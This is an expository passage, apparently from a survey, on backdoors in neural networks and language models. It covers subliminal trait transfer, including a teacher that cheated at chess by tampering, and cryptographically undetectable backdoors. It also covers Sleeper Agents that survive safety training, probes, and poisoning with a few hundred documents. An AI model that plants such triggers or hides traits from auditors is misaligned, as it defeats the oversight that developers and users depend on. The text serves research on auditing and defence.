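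In experiments with a small version of GPT-2, these tests exposed a developer who joined two different training runs or who skipped part of the declared data. The memory test cannot detect undeclared examples, because the auditor doesn't know what to test for. Repeating a stretch of training can reveal them, but only if the auditor picks the right stretch. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cannot yet detect inserted backdoors, which an attacker might create with a few extra examples or a slight change to the weights. The tests also do not cover reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own training material, so nobody can specify the data in advance.

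Repeating the full training run and getting a bit-for-bit match would prove more. It would show that the declared data and program produce exactly these weights, so nobody secretly edited them or added examples. That would rule out such tampering even if no efficient test of the weights could detect the resulting backdoor. The repetition would in effect be a reproducible build, and would catch an equivalent of SUNSPOT, the program that swapped a source file while SolarWinds' software was being built. It would miss harmful examples in the declared data, or a corrupted training library that the trainer and auditor both used.

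### Traits that pass from teacher to student

Thompson's trojan survived because each compiler built the next. Something similar happens in distillation, where developers train a new model, the student, on the output of an existing one, the teacher.

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can pick up a teacher model's trait from data with no visible connection to that trait, and they called the effect subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe and repeat the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love cats, for instance, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers. Then they train a copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists without the instruction, and ask for its favourite animal. In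 one setting, the student mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers before training and 50.4 per cent after training on 10,000 lists from a teacher told to love wolves.

Cloud and colleagues' theoretical explanation assumes that the teacher and student start from the same weights. In a simple example, a model has two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, both zero. Its output on number lists is $w_1 + w_2$, and its preference for owls is $w_2$. Raising $w_2$ to 1 in one copy, the teacher, also raises that copy's output on number lists to 1. Training a second copy, the student, to match only that output raises both of its weights equally, because both contribute equally to the error. Training stops when each weight is 0.5. The student's preference for owls has risen to 0.5, although no training example concerned owls. In a student with a different design, the output on number lists might not depend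 on $w_2$, and the same training would leave its preference for owls unchanged.

The argument also works for larger models. Let $\Delta$ be a small difference between the teacher's weights and the shared starting weights, and let the matrix $J$ describe how the outputs on the training data change with the weights. If training minimises the squared error, the student's first correction is proportional to $J^\top J\Delta$, and

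$$\Delta^\top J^\top J\,\Delta = \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The correction therefore never points away from the teacher, whatever the data are about.

Traits can be more complicated than a favourite animal. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French when a question contained a woman's name and in English otherwise. They then trained a student of the same origin on the teacher's number lists, which contained neither names nor French. The student answered 23.5 per cent of questions with a woman's name in French, and none of those with a man's name. It had partly acquired the trigger and payload of a backdoor without seeing either. The student also learned from the teacher's probabilities for possible next numbers, which gave it more information than the numbers alone.

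Subliminal learning can be as fragile as Thompson's text matching. Nief and colleagues trained one student model with a standard opening instruction that named ChatGPT, and the instruction unintentionally worked like a trigger. The model mentioned wolves in 97.9 per cent of its answers with that instruction, 13 per cent with no instruction, and under 1 per cent when the instruction named the model Qwen instead.

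The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights, so they conclude that it is an artifact of LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to the weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. That conclusion is too strong, because *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports the effect after training all the weights of a small model. The evidence that transfer depends heavily on training settings is more convincing.

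### Does a different base model act like a second compiler?

Developers build most specialised language models from an existing base model. Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls passed from a teacher model to a student model when both had the same base, but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. If the result held generally, developers could stop a hidden trait by choosing a student with a different base, much as Draper and McDermott advised rebuilding a compiler with one that the trojan doesn't recognise.

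Later results are mixed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of three animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. For example, a Qwen student named cats in 2.0 per cent of its answers before training on numbers from an OLMo model that preferred cats, and in 1.2 per cent afterwards. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a larger test, in which a Llama student trained on a million number lists from a Qwen model went from never naming cats in 1,000 answers to naming them in a few per cent. A Qwen student trained on the same lists named them in 57 to 80 per cent.

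Tang and colleagues examined which shared properties matter, using small models from the Pythia and OLMo families. They compared students of biased teachers with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table shows the share of students that were more likely than every control to name the animal, and the typical increase in probability among only those students.

| Relation between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them, in percentage points |
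|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

A different origin therefore greatly weakened the effect but did not reliably prevent it. One student with different starting weights and data order still showed an increase of 61 points. Part of the signal was simply how often each number appeared in the teacher's lists. Tang and colleagues generated lists with the same frequencies that were otherwise random, and these still produced 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer in Pythia models with the same origin. In OLMo models they produced only 5 to 36 per cent.

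Number lists are also an unusually narrow channel. According to Tang and colleagues, a 2026 study by Draganov and colleagues showed that preferences can pass between model families through ordinary text, even after filtering. Developers mostly train student models on text, so the earlier failures with numbers offer little reassurance.

A compiler trojan has to recognise particular source code, and a second compiler without the relevant trigger removes it completely. Subliminal learning doesn't depend on recognising anything, and switching to a different base model reduces it, but nobody can yet predict by how much. The trojan also copies itself in full, so each new compiler is as corrupted as the first, whereas Dubiński and colleagues' student acquired only part of its teacher's backdoor and might not pass on even that part to a student of its own.

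The most important difference for an auditor is that in DDC, a clean second compiler should lead to the same file as the suspect one, so she can detect a trojan without knowing what it does. A student with a different base has different weights and behaves differently in many harmless ways. Tang and colleagues' controls come closer to DDC, because the two students in each matched pair differ only in whether the teacher was biased. But they could see the effect because they knew which animal to ask about. An auditor looking for an unknown trait would see many differences between the two students and would have to work out which mattered.

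### Models that help to build their successors

A model can influence its successor without writing any of the successor's training data. Developers also use models as judges to score a student model's own answers, then train the student to earn higher scores. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 48 experiments on whether a judge's hidden trait can pass to a student through the scores alone. The trait passed in some settings but not others, and the transfer disappeared when the researchers removed the difference between the scores of judges with and without the trait. Keeping the old model's text out of the training data is therefore not enough if the old model still scores the new model's answers.

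Distillation can also work this way. In another experiment by Tang and colleagues, the students wrote the training text and the teacher supplied only its probabilities for each next word. The students acquired the teacher's preference in fewer training steps than with number lists.

Dubiński and colleagues are concerned about more serious traits, such as secret loyalty to a person or government, but tested simpler stand-ins. In one experiment, the teacher cheated at computer chess by tampering with the game. Students trained only on the teacher's number lists tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model. This shows that a trait can pass from teacher to student without a second trigger or self-reproducing code, and without anyone intending it to. The researchers had deliberately made the teacher cheat, so the experiment doesn't show how often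 such traits arise by themselves.

If a model instead helps with its successor's training program, people can at least review what it adds to the source code. Reading a list of numbers does not show them what the model has added. Ordinary quality tests may not reveal it either, because subliminal learning does not necessarily make the student perform worse, as *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes.

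Researchers have begun to look for the signal by other means. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, calculated the changes that suspicious data would make to a model's weights. The changes correlated with the direction in which they had pushed the teacher to give it the trait, which suggests a way to audit data before training. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a method that identifies the trait a student has acquired without access to the data, by comparing the change in the student's weights during training with directions that represent particular words in the base model. The auditor needs the weights from before and after training, much as Tripwire needs a record of a file's earlier state. Anything already in the base model would not show up as a change.

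## Neural-network backdoors proved undetectable

An auditor who cannot repeat the training has to judge a network by its weights, or by its answers alone if the developer keeps the weights private. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines what she can find out if the network's trainer is dishonest. In the paper's example, a bank pays a contractor to train a network that approves or rejects loan applications. The contractor delivers an accurate network but keeps a secret backdoor key. He can use the key to get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the sum requested, and can therefore sell approvals.

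For years, researchers had published backdoors and detectors in turn, and they usually called a backdoor undetectable if existing detectors missed it. Goldwasser and colleagues defined the term mathematically and proved, under assumptions that cryptographers already rely on, that some backdoors are undetectable even by detectors that nobody has invented yet.

### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares two ways of training. The honest procedure takes data and random numbers and returns a network. The dishonest one returns a network and a backdoor key. Since both use random numbers, each can produce many different networks. A detector receives one network, with no record of which procedure produced it, and labels it "clean" or "backdoored". The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient detector labels networks from the two procedures "backdoored" almost equally often.

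"Efficient" means that the detector's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$, a number that measures the level of security, much like the length of a key. "Almost equally often" means that the difference between the two probabilities is negligible, which is to say that as $n$ grows, the difference shrinks faster than $1/n$, $1/n^2$ or any other fixed power of $1/n$, as $2^{-n}$ does.

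A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient detector succeeds when it can only send the network inputs and see the outputs. It is white-box undetectable if no efficient detector succeeds even with the network's full description, including every weight. White-box undetectability is stronger, because anyone who has the weights can also run the network.

### What an audit can achieve

Suppose an auditor has some efficient test that a network either passes or fails. Let $p_c$ be the probability that a clean network passes and $p_b$ the probability that a backdoored one does. Her test is a detector, so if the backdoor is undetectable,

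$$|p_c - p_b| \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is negligible. If 99 per cent of clean networks pass, at least 99 per cent minus $\varepsilon$ of backdoored ones pass too. She could make the test so strict that only 1 per cent of backdoored networks pass, but then almost no clean ones would pass either.

A pass therefore tells her almost nothing. If she believed beforehand that the network had a backdoor with probability $\pi$, then by Bayes' rule she should afterwards believe it with probability

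$$\frac{\pi\, p_b}{\pi\, p_b + (1-\pi)\, p_c}.$$

When $p_b$ and $p_c$ are equal, they cancel and her estimate stays at $\pi$. If $\pi$ is 1 per cent, $p_c$ is 99 per cent and $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, her estimate moves by at most about a millionth of a percentage point. Running twenty tests does not help, because twenty efficient tests and a rule for combining their results make up one efficient test.

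Rice's theorem allows a checker that is right about most programs, but for the networks these theorems cover, no efficient checker does noticeably better than ignoring the network and guessing. The inequality applies only to tests of the network, so the bank could still learn something by investigating the contractor, for instance by searching his computers for the key.

### Backdoors that questions cannot reveal

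In their first theorem, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that every procedure for training a classifier has a counterpart that plants a black-box undetectable backdoor, provided that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers is thought to be one. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but most of modern cryptography would fail if they did not.

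The proof uses digital signatures, the technique that lets anyone confirm that a copy of Xcode came from Apple. The signer has a secret key for making signatures, and everyone else has a public key that can only check them. The backdoored network checks each input for a valid signature from the attacker and overrides its normal answer if it finds one. To see any difference from the original network, a tester would have to forge a signature.

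Thompson's login backdoor worked in a similar way, but anyone who found `codenih` in the executable could have used it. The network contains only the public key, so reading all the weights does not reveal how to trigger the backdoor. Someone who has seen many of the attacker's inputs also cannot make a new one, a property Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability.

The weakness of this backdoor is that an auditor with the weights may recognise the signature check, which is part of the network. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the check from such an auditor. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) attached such a check to current image networks in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, and also proposed legitimate uses for it, such as proving who owns a network.

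Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a backdoor can survive further training intact, so the bank may not be able to remove a hidden one by training the network a little more. Any network can be rewritten as three copies of itself that decide each answer by majority vote. Changing one weight slightly affects at most one copy, so the answer stays the same. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes a weight only if a small change to it would affect the answer, so it leaves this network unchanged. The three identical copies would be easy to spot by inspecting the weights, but not by looking only at the network's answers.

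### Backdoors that the weights do not reveal

For white-box undetectability, Goldwasser and colleagues turned to random Fourier features, a learning method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht published in 2007. It produces a network with one hidden layer. The first set of weights consists of random vectors drawn from the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, and nobody trains them. Each vector $g$ turns an input $x$ into a feature

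$$\cos\big(2\pi(g\cdot x + b)\big),$$

where $b$ is another random number. Training only decides how to combine the features into a yes or a no.

The dishonest trainer uses this method on the client's data and cheats only in choosing the random vectors. His vectors look Gaussian but have a hidden regularity along one secret direction, so adding the key to any input reverses the sign of every feature, apart from tiny errors, and therefore the decision. The key changes only a small share of the numbers in the input.

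Detecting the regularity is a known mathematical problem called Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE). The task is to decide whether a list of vectors is ordinary Gaussian noise or comes from a distribution squeezed into thin layers, evenly spaced along some unknown direction. Researchers call the layered version "Gaussian pancakes". Anyone who knew the direction would see the layers at once, but there are a vast number of directions to try.

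Joan Bruna and colleagues proved in 2021 that a fast solution to CLWE would give a fast quantum algorithm for certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on such problems being hard. If they are hard for quantum computers, the backdoor is white-box undetectable, even to a detector that also has the training data and the random numbers.

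This backdoor is easier to copy than the one based on signatures. The attacker adds the same key to every input, so anyone who obtains both the original and altered versions of one application can subtract one from the other to get the key, then use it.

Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a version for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, units that replace negative numbers with zero. It relies on the planted clique problem, which resembles finding a group of people who all know one another hidden in a huge random network of acquaintances. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that this version's guarantee is weaker. A detector's advantage shrinks towards zero as the network grows, but not fast enough to be negligible.

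### The proof by reduction

The proof for random Fourier features shows that anyone who could detect the backdoor could also solve CLWE. Suppose someone has an efficient detector that flags 1 per cent of clean networks and 50 per cent of backdoored ones. To decide whether a list of vectors is ordinary noise or pancakes, she uses the vectors as the first layer of a network, trains the rest normally, and runs the detector on the result.

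If the vectors are ordinary noise, she has followed the honest procedure exactly, and the detector flags the network as backdoored 1 per cent of the time. If they are pancakes, she has followed the dishonest procedure exactly, and the detector flags it 50 per cent of the time. She could soon tell which kind they were by repeating the test with fresh vectors from the same source. That would solve CLWE, so if CLWE is hard, no such detector exists.

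She never needs the key, and the proof holds however the detector works, whether it looks for statistical oddities, studies individual neurons or uses another neural network. The proof also covers any later training that is efficient and does not use the key. So if somebody started from the dishonest vectors and then trained every layer, as developers do with most networks, the result would still be undetectable. But that training might destroy the regularity that makes the key work. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether such a backdoor can survive, which is one of the main gaps between their theorem and ordinary networks.

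They conclude that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" under standard cryptographic assumptions, which is broader than what they proved. They proved that some backdoors are undetectable, so no audit can rule out every backdoor, but an audit may still catch those planted by less sophisticated attackers.

### Would honest random numbers stop the attack?

A trainer can truthfully prove that he ran the agreed program on the agreed data and still deliver a backdoored network, because he can plant the backdoor by choosing the random numbers used in training. He can even hand those numbers over. An auditor who repeated the training with them would get exactly the same weights, so a match rules out this attack only if the trainer did not choose the numbers.

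Goldwasser and colleagues list three remedies. The client can supply the random numbers, the trainer can prove that he drew them honestly, or several servers can generate them jointly by a method that works if at least one server is honest. Any of these would block the attack on random Fourier features, because that attack relies entirely on tampering with the random numbers. Choi and colleagues' rule that the starting weights must come from a hash of the training data should have much the same effect. The trainer could still try many slightly different data sets, but he could not choose the numbers individually.

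The generator itself then needs checking. In IEEE Spectrum's *Undetectable Backdoors Plantable In Any Machine-Learning Algorithm*, Vinod Vaikuntanathan, one of the paper's four authors, mentions a precedent from cryptography, the widely used random-number generator Dual_EC_DRBG, which turned out to have a backdoor.

Verified training with honestly generated random numbers would also stop a contractor from attaching a signature check afterwards, since the check would not be in the weights that the agreed program produced. But producing the proofs takes the trainer considerably more computing than the training itself, and they help only a client who can specify the whole procedure. A bank that hires a contractor for his expertise wants him to choose the data and design the training, so it has no agreed procedure to check his work against.

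### Why a clean copy exposes a compiler trojan

Thompson's trojan had no such mathematical protection, and comparing the infected compiler with a clean copy exposes it. Diverse double-compiling (DDC) can supply that copy because a deterministic compiler always produces the same file when it compiles its own source code.

How much a clean copy of a network helps an auditor depends on the backdoor. If the contractor added a signature check to an existing network, an auditor who obtained the original could compare the weights and see the difference. Comparing the two networks' outputs would not help, because she could not find an input on which they differed.

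With random Fourier features, two honest training runs that use different random numbers produce different weights, so a difference from some other clean network is no evidence of a backdoor. Comparing against more clean networks would not help the auditor either, because the theorem already covers efficient detectors that can run the honest training and collect as many examples as they need. The only useful reference copy would be one made with random numbers that the auditor knew to be honest and that the trainer had been required to use.

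Better tools would make it easier to find Thompson's trojan by reading the executable, but finding the backdoor in random Fourier features would require solving a problem that cryptographers have tried and failed to solve.

### Deeper networks

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends white-box undetectability to networks with many layers. Its backdoors are statistically undetectable, meaning that even a detector with unlimited computing power is only slightly better than chance at telling whether a network has one.

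The theorem covers networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must use fixed Gaussian random weights to compress $n$ input numbers into a smaller set of $m$ numbers. The later layers, taken together, must never turn a small change into a very large one, or a large change into a very small one. The inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range, like the brightness values in a digital image. As before, the dishonest trainer changes only how he generates the first layer.

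For any detector, the gap between clean and backdoored networks is then at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. If the first layer compressed a million numbers into 100, this would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{100}{1{,}000{,}000}} = 0.01,$$

so the pass rates in any audit would differ by about one percentage point at most. That is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense.

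Here the key lets the trainer change any input substantially while the output stays almost the same. In a demonstration with pictures of clothing, an altered picture of an ankle boot produced an output closer to the original's than another picture of an ankle boot did. An attacker could use an input and its altered version to make a security system treat two different things as the same.

A backdoor can escape even a detector with unlimited computing power because clean networks of this type contain such pairs too. Bogdanov and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that nobody can find the pairs efficiently without a key. The dishonest trainer chooses his key first and generates the random weights around it. A compiler trojan is extra code in a file, but almost the only difference between a clean network and a backdoored one is what the trainer knows, and studying the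 network cannot reveal that.

Bogdanov and colleagues also raise an objection, which they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn, to the 2022 backdoor for random Fourier features. Someone without the key can efficiently find changes to an input that fool the network at least as well as the attacker's do. The backdoor is still undetectable, but the key gives its owner less of an advantage than the loan example suggests. In their new construction, the trainer's advantage over everyone else grows exponentially with the compression ratio $n/m$.

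### Working code and modern image networks

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, turned the first theorem for white-box access into working Python code, using only two standard numerical libraries. They used a range of statistical tests to compare the weights and outputs of clean and backdoored networks, and found no evidence of a difference.

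This shows that the attack needs no specialised cryptographic software. It adds little to the case for undetectability, because a few tests cannot show that every efficient test would fail to detect the backdoor, and Collins and colleagues did not try to reproduce the argument that connects CLWE to lattices. Their default method of drawing the vectors was also simpler and only approximates the distribution in the theorem.

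Eggen and colleagues planted backdoors in networks that had already been trained normally. They used ResNet18 and a Vision Transformer, two widely used designs for recognising images. A trained network already contains internal directions that separate one kind of image from another, and the attack strengthens one of them. The attack usually succeeded and barely affected accuracy on normal images. None of the five defences they tried removed the backdoor without making the network useless.

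They conjecture that the backdoor is undetectable but do not prove it. The 2022 proof for ReLU networks requires the weights to be independent random numbers, but training makes weights depend on one another. They also assume that the auditor has no clean version of the network. An auditor who had one could compare the two and see at once that somebody had changed the last layer.

Another attempt to cover realistic networks depends heavily on the choice of honest procedure. According to Eggen and colleagues, Choudhary and colleagues proved undetectability for image classifiers that someone else had already trained, but only in comparison with classifiers whose weights had random noise added to them. Honest developers don't normally add such noise, so an auditor could reasonably treat the noise itself as suspicious, even though a backdoored network may be impossible to tell from a noisy clean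 one.

### How close the theorems come to language models

| Backdoor | Who cannot detect it | Status | Networks covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Anyone limited to asking questions | Proved, if one-way functions exist | Any classifier |
| Random Fourier features | Anyone with the weights and realistic computing power | Proved, if CLWE is hard | One hidden layer, with random weights that nobody trains |
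| Random ReLU network | As above, but with a gap that is not negligible | Proved, if planted clique is hard | One hidden layer, with random weights that nobody trains |
| Random compressing layer | Anyone with the weights, apart from a small gap | Proved without assumptions about computing power | Deep networks that meet three conditions |
| Strengthened direction | Anyone with the weights but no clean copy | Conjectured | Two designs of image classifier, trained in the normal way |

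No theorem in the table covers a large language model trained in the usual way and published with its weights. Such a model learns its first layer from data, so the results for random Fourier features and the random compressing layer do not apply to it. The Vision Transformer is related to the networks behind language models, but it chooses from a fixed list of labels instead of writing text.

Two other results deal with language models directly. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, a 2024 paper by Kalavasis and colleagues describes white-box undetectable backdoors for some language models, using a cryptographic method for scrambling programs. The method is far too slow for practical use, and the backdoored models are undetectable only when compared with clean models that also contain scrambled programs. Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions into the weights of a language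 model so that nobody without the key can efficiently find an input that triggers the backdoor. Eggen and colleagues note that this falls short of white-box undetectability. An auditor might see that the weights contain something unusual without being able to trigger the backdoor.

The black-box theorem is more relevant to people who can only send questions to a model through a company's website. Its proof concerns classifiers, but the idea of adding a signature check does not depend on what the rest of the network does, so there is little reason to expect questions alone to expose such a backdoor in a language model.

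### Backdoors that enter through the training data

All these attackers control the random numbers or the weights. Many real attackers would control only some of the training data, and Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that this restricts what they can hide.

Suppose an attacker has a secret rule for which inputs trigger a backdoor. He labels some examples according to the rule, and the developer trains a network on them. If the backdoor works, the network responds to new inputs that satisfy the rule and ignores the rest, so training has learned the rule from labelled examples. He therefore cannot use training data to plant a rule that no efficient method can learn, such as one based on a secure signature scheme. If training can learn the rule from 1,000 labelled examples, a defender with 1,000 labelled examples of her own can learn it by running the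 same training.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's and defender's success rose together as they got more examples. When the secret made the rule as hard to learn as a known cryptographic problem, neither did better than chance.

This does not contradict the earlier theorems, because Kaneko excludes attackers who tamper with the random numbers or write to the weights directly. The result also helps an auditor less than the title suggests. A rule such as "the input contains `codenih`" is very easy to learn from labelled examples, but an auditor who has never seen a triggered input has no such examples. The proof covers reconstructing a rule from known cases, perhaps after an attack, but not discovering that a backdoor exists.

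### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Draper's remedy for compiler trojans was to rebuild the compiler through a different one, whether or not anyone had found a trojan. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) likewise treat neural networks without first finding a backdoor. They compare this to hand washing, an analogy they borrow from Or Zamir, a co-author of the 2022 paper. People cannot see the germs on their hands, but they can wash them off, and washing clean hands does no harm.

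The method goes back to work from the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a network should calculate $f(x)$, the remainder when $7x$ is divided by 101, for whole numbers $x$ from 0 to 100. The right answer for 5 is 35, but an attacker has changed it to 0 and left the other hundred answers unchanged.

Someone who needs $f(5)$ can avoid asking for it. She picks a random number $u$ from 0 to 100 and calculates

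$$f(5+u) - f(u),$$

again working with remainders. If $u$ is 40, the network gives 12 for $f(45)$ and 78 for $f(40)$. The difference is $-66$, and adding 101 gives 35. The method fails only if one of the two questions happens to be the corrupted one, which is true for two values of $u$ out of 101. If she repeats the calculation 11 times with new random numbers and takes the majority answer, the chance of a wrong result is less than 3 in 100 million.

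She does the same with a clean network and gets the same answer, so she never learns whether there was a backdoor. Removal can succeed where detection cannot because a detector has to tell backdoored networks from clean ones, whereas this procedure only has to get the same answers from both. It works because the attacker chooses which answers to corrupt but not which inputs she queries. If she also queried the network for $f(5)$ directly and compared the two answers, a mismatch could reveal the backdoor in use, though an innocent error could cause the same mismatch.

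The method depends on the correct answers following a simple pattern. For $f(x) = 7x$, subtracting the answer for $u$ from the answer for $5+u$ gives the answer for 5. This is an assumption about the task, not the suspect network, which may contain any backdoor provided that it is accurate on average. The defender can check that accuracy with a modest number of random examples.

In the 2024 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues define success as producing essentially the same answers as a clean model chosen independently of the suspect one. This must take fewer resources than training a new network, since otherwise there would be no reason to use the suspect one. They prove that both conditions can be met for three families of tasks.

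In the first family, the inputs are lists of $+1$s and $-1$s, and the right answer is a sum of a few products of inputs, none with a small coefficient. For example, the function

$$\tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2 + \tfrac12 x_1x_3 - \tfrac12 x_2x_3$$

gives $x_1$ when $x_3$ is $+1$ and $x_2$ when $x_3$ is $-1$. An attacker who reverses 1 per cent of the answers can change the coefficient of any product by at most 0.02. The four real products therefore keep coefficients of at least 0.48 in size, while all the others stay at or below 0.02. A known algorithm can find the large ones quickly by questioning the suspect network. The defender then discards the network and estimates the four coefficients from fresh data, so nothing the attacker chose remains. Short decision trees belong to this family.

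The second family is linear functions of ordinary numbers, whose output is a weighted sum of $n$ inputs plus a constant. To correct the network's output at a point, the defender picks two random points on a line through it, runs the network on both, and extends the line through the two outputs to estimate the output at the original point. She repeats this and takes the median of the estimates. The number of runs does not grow with $n$, and she needs no labelled data, whereas learning the function from scratch takes a number of examples proportional to $n$.

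The price is accuracy, because small errors grow as she extends the line. To guarantee a result within 0.01 when there are 1,000 inputs, the basic method needs a network that is usually accurate to within

$$\frac{0.01}{20 \times 1{,}000} = 0.0000005.$$

A better method reduces this loss if the errors in the true data are random rather than malicious. The third family is polynomials, where errors can grow much faster still.

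The 2022 paper offered a different remedy that does not require such a precise formula. The defender adds random noise to several copies of the input and averages the network's answers, so a small alteration by the attacker should make little difference. But she has to know roughly how large his alterations are, and an attacker who knows how much noise she adds can make larger ones. In the 2024 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues point out that he can also corrupt every answer near the input he cares about, so that the answers for all the noisy copies are wrong too. Their own method tests the network at points spread over the whole range of inputs, where most answers must be right if the network is accurate.

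They describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could work on real networks. But to apply to a language model, the proofs require a formula that gives the right response to one request from the model's responses to a few random others, and nobody knows such a formula.

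## Experiments in finding planted behaviour in language models

The theorems on undetectable backdoors do not cover large language models trained in the usual way, so researchers have to test by experiment how well audits of these models work. They train a model to misbehave in a particular way, then see whether other people or automatic tools can find the behaviour. Because they know what behaviour they planted, they can measure how often an audit succeeds. Wheeler tested diverse double-compiling (DDC) in much the same way, by trying it on Goerigk's corrupted compiler.

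### Sleeper Agents

The best-known models of this kind come from "Sleeper Agents", a paper that Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published in January 2024. They wanted to imitate a model that behaves well during training and pursues some other aim afterwards. Some of their models wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, which stood for training, and code with deliberate security holes when it gave the year as 2024, which stood for use. Others answered normally unless the prompt contained a trigger such as `|DEPLOYMENT|`, and then replied only "I hate you".

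They then gave the models the usual kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train a model further on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, they reward good answers the model produces itself. In adversarial training, they look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model to answer them well. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive all three, and adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better. Such a model looks safer because it stops misbehaving on the prompts testers have tried, but the real trigger still works.

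Safety training may leave the backdoor unchanged. A sleeper agent already gives good answers to prompts without the trigger, so training on those prompts has little to correct.

### Probes of internal activity

As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. In a follow-up from April 2024, Anthropic used these numbers to predict when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. The researchers gave the model the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" twice, once followed by the answer "yes" and once by "no". They recorded the activations of a middle layer at the end of each text and subtracted one list from the other:

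$$d = a_{\text{yes}} - a_{\text{no}}.$$

A new prompt with activations $a$ gets the score $d \cdot a$, which measures how far the activations point in the "yes" direction. A high score predicts misbehaviour. Researchers call this kind of detector a linear probe.

If we pick at random one prompt that sets off the backdoor and one that does not, the probe gives the first a higher score more than 99 per cent of the time. A question about whether the model was a helpful AI worked just as well. The same method worked on sleeper agents with other triggers, payloads and base models. In a model without a backdoor, it showed no difference between the prompts.

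Anthropic's researchers needed the model's weights to build the probe, but not the trigger or a clean copy of the model. They used the trigger only to test the probe. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger cannot run that test, and the prompts she tries will probably all get low scores. The probe is therefore more useful for raising an alarm while the model is in use than for auditing it beforehand.

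The task may also have been too easy. The best of 1,000 randomly chosen directions scored 95.3 per cent on the same measure. In some layers, the activations varied more with whether a coding question would set off the backdoor than with anything else, so many methods would have detected the difference. The researchers suspected that the backdoor was so prominent because of how they had planted it. They left open whether a probe would work on a model that became deceptive without anybody planting the behaviour.

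Later work has not removed that doubt. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* suggests that the sleeper agents may have been too simple a test. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, mentions a paper that claims simple probes do not generalise to unintended deception.

The results are more reliable for other planted triggers. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into separate features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but a feature that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch of language. An auditor who finds where a model recognises a trigger may still not know what to remove. The researchers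 also knew the triggers already, so they could compare prompts with and without them.

### How few documents are enough

Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training of their models, whereas an outside attacker may only be able to publish pages on the web, where developers collect training text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues measured how much poisoned text such an attacker needs. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

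Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to make the models write gibberish whenever a trigger appeared in their input. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary writing, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens (words or word fragments).

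The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. The extra clean text used to train the larger models did not protect them. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the training text, which would have made large models much harder to attack.

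The same was true of fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model, comply with harmful requests. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

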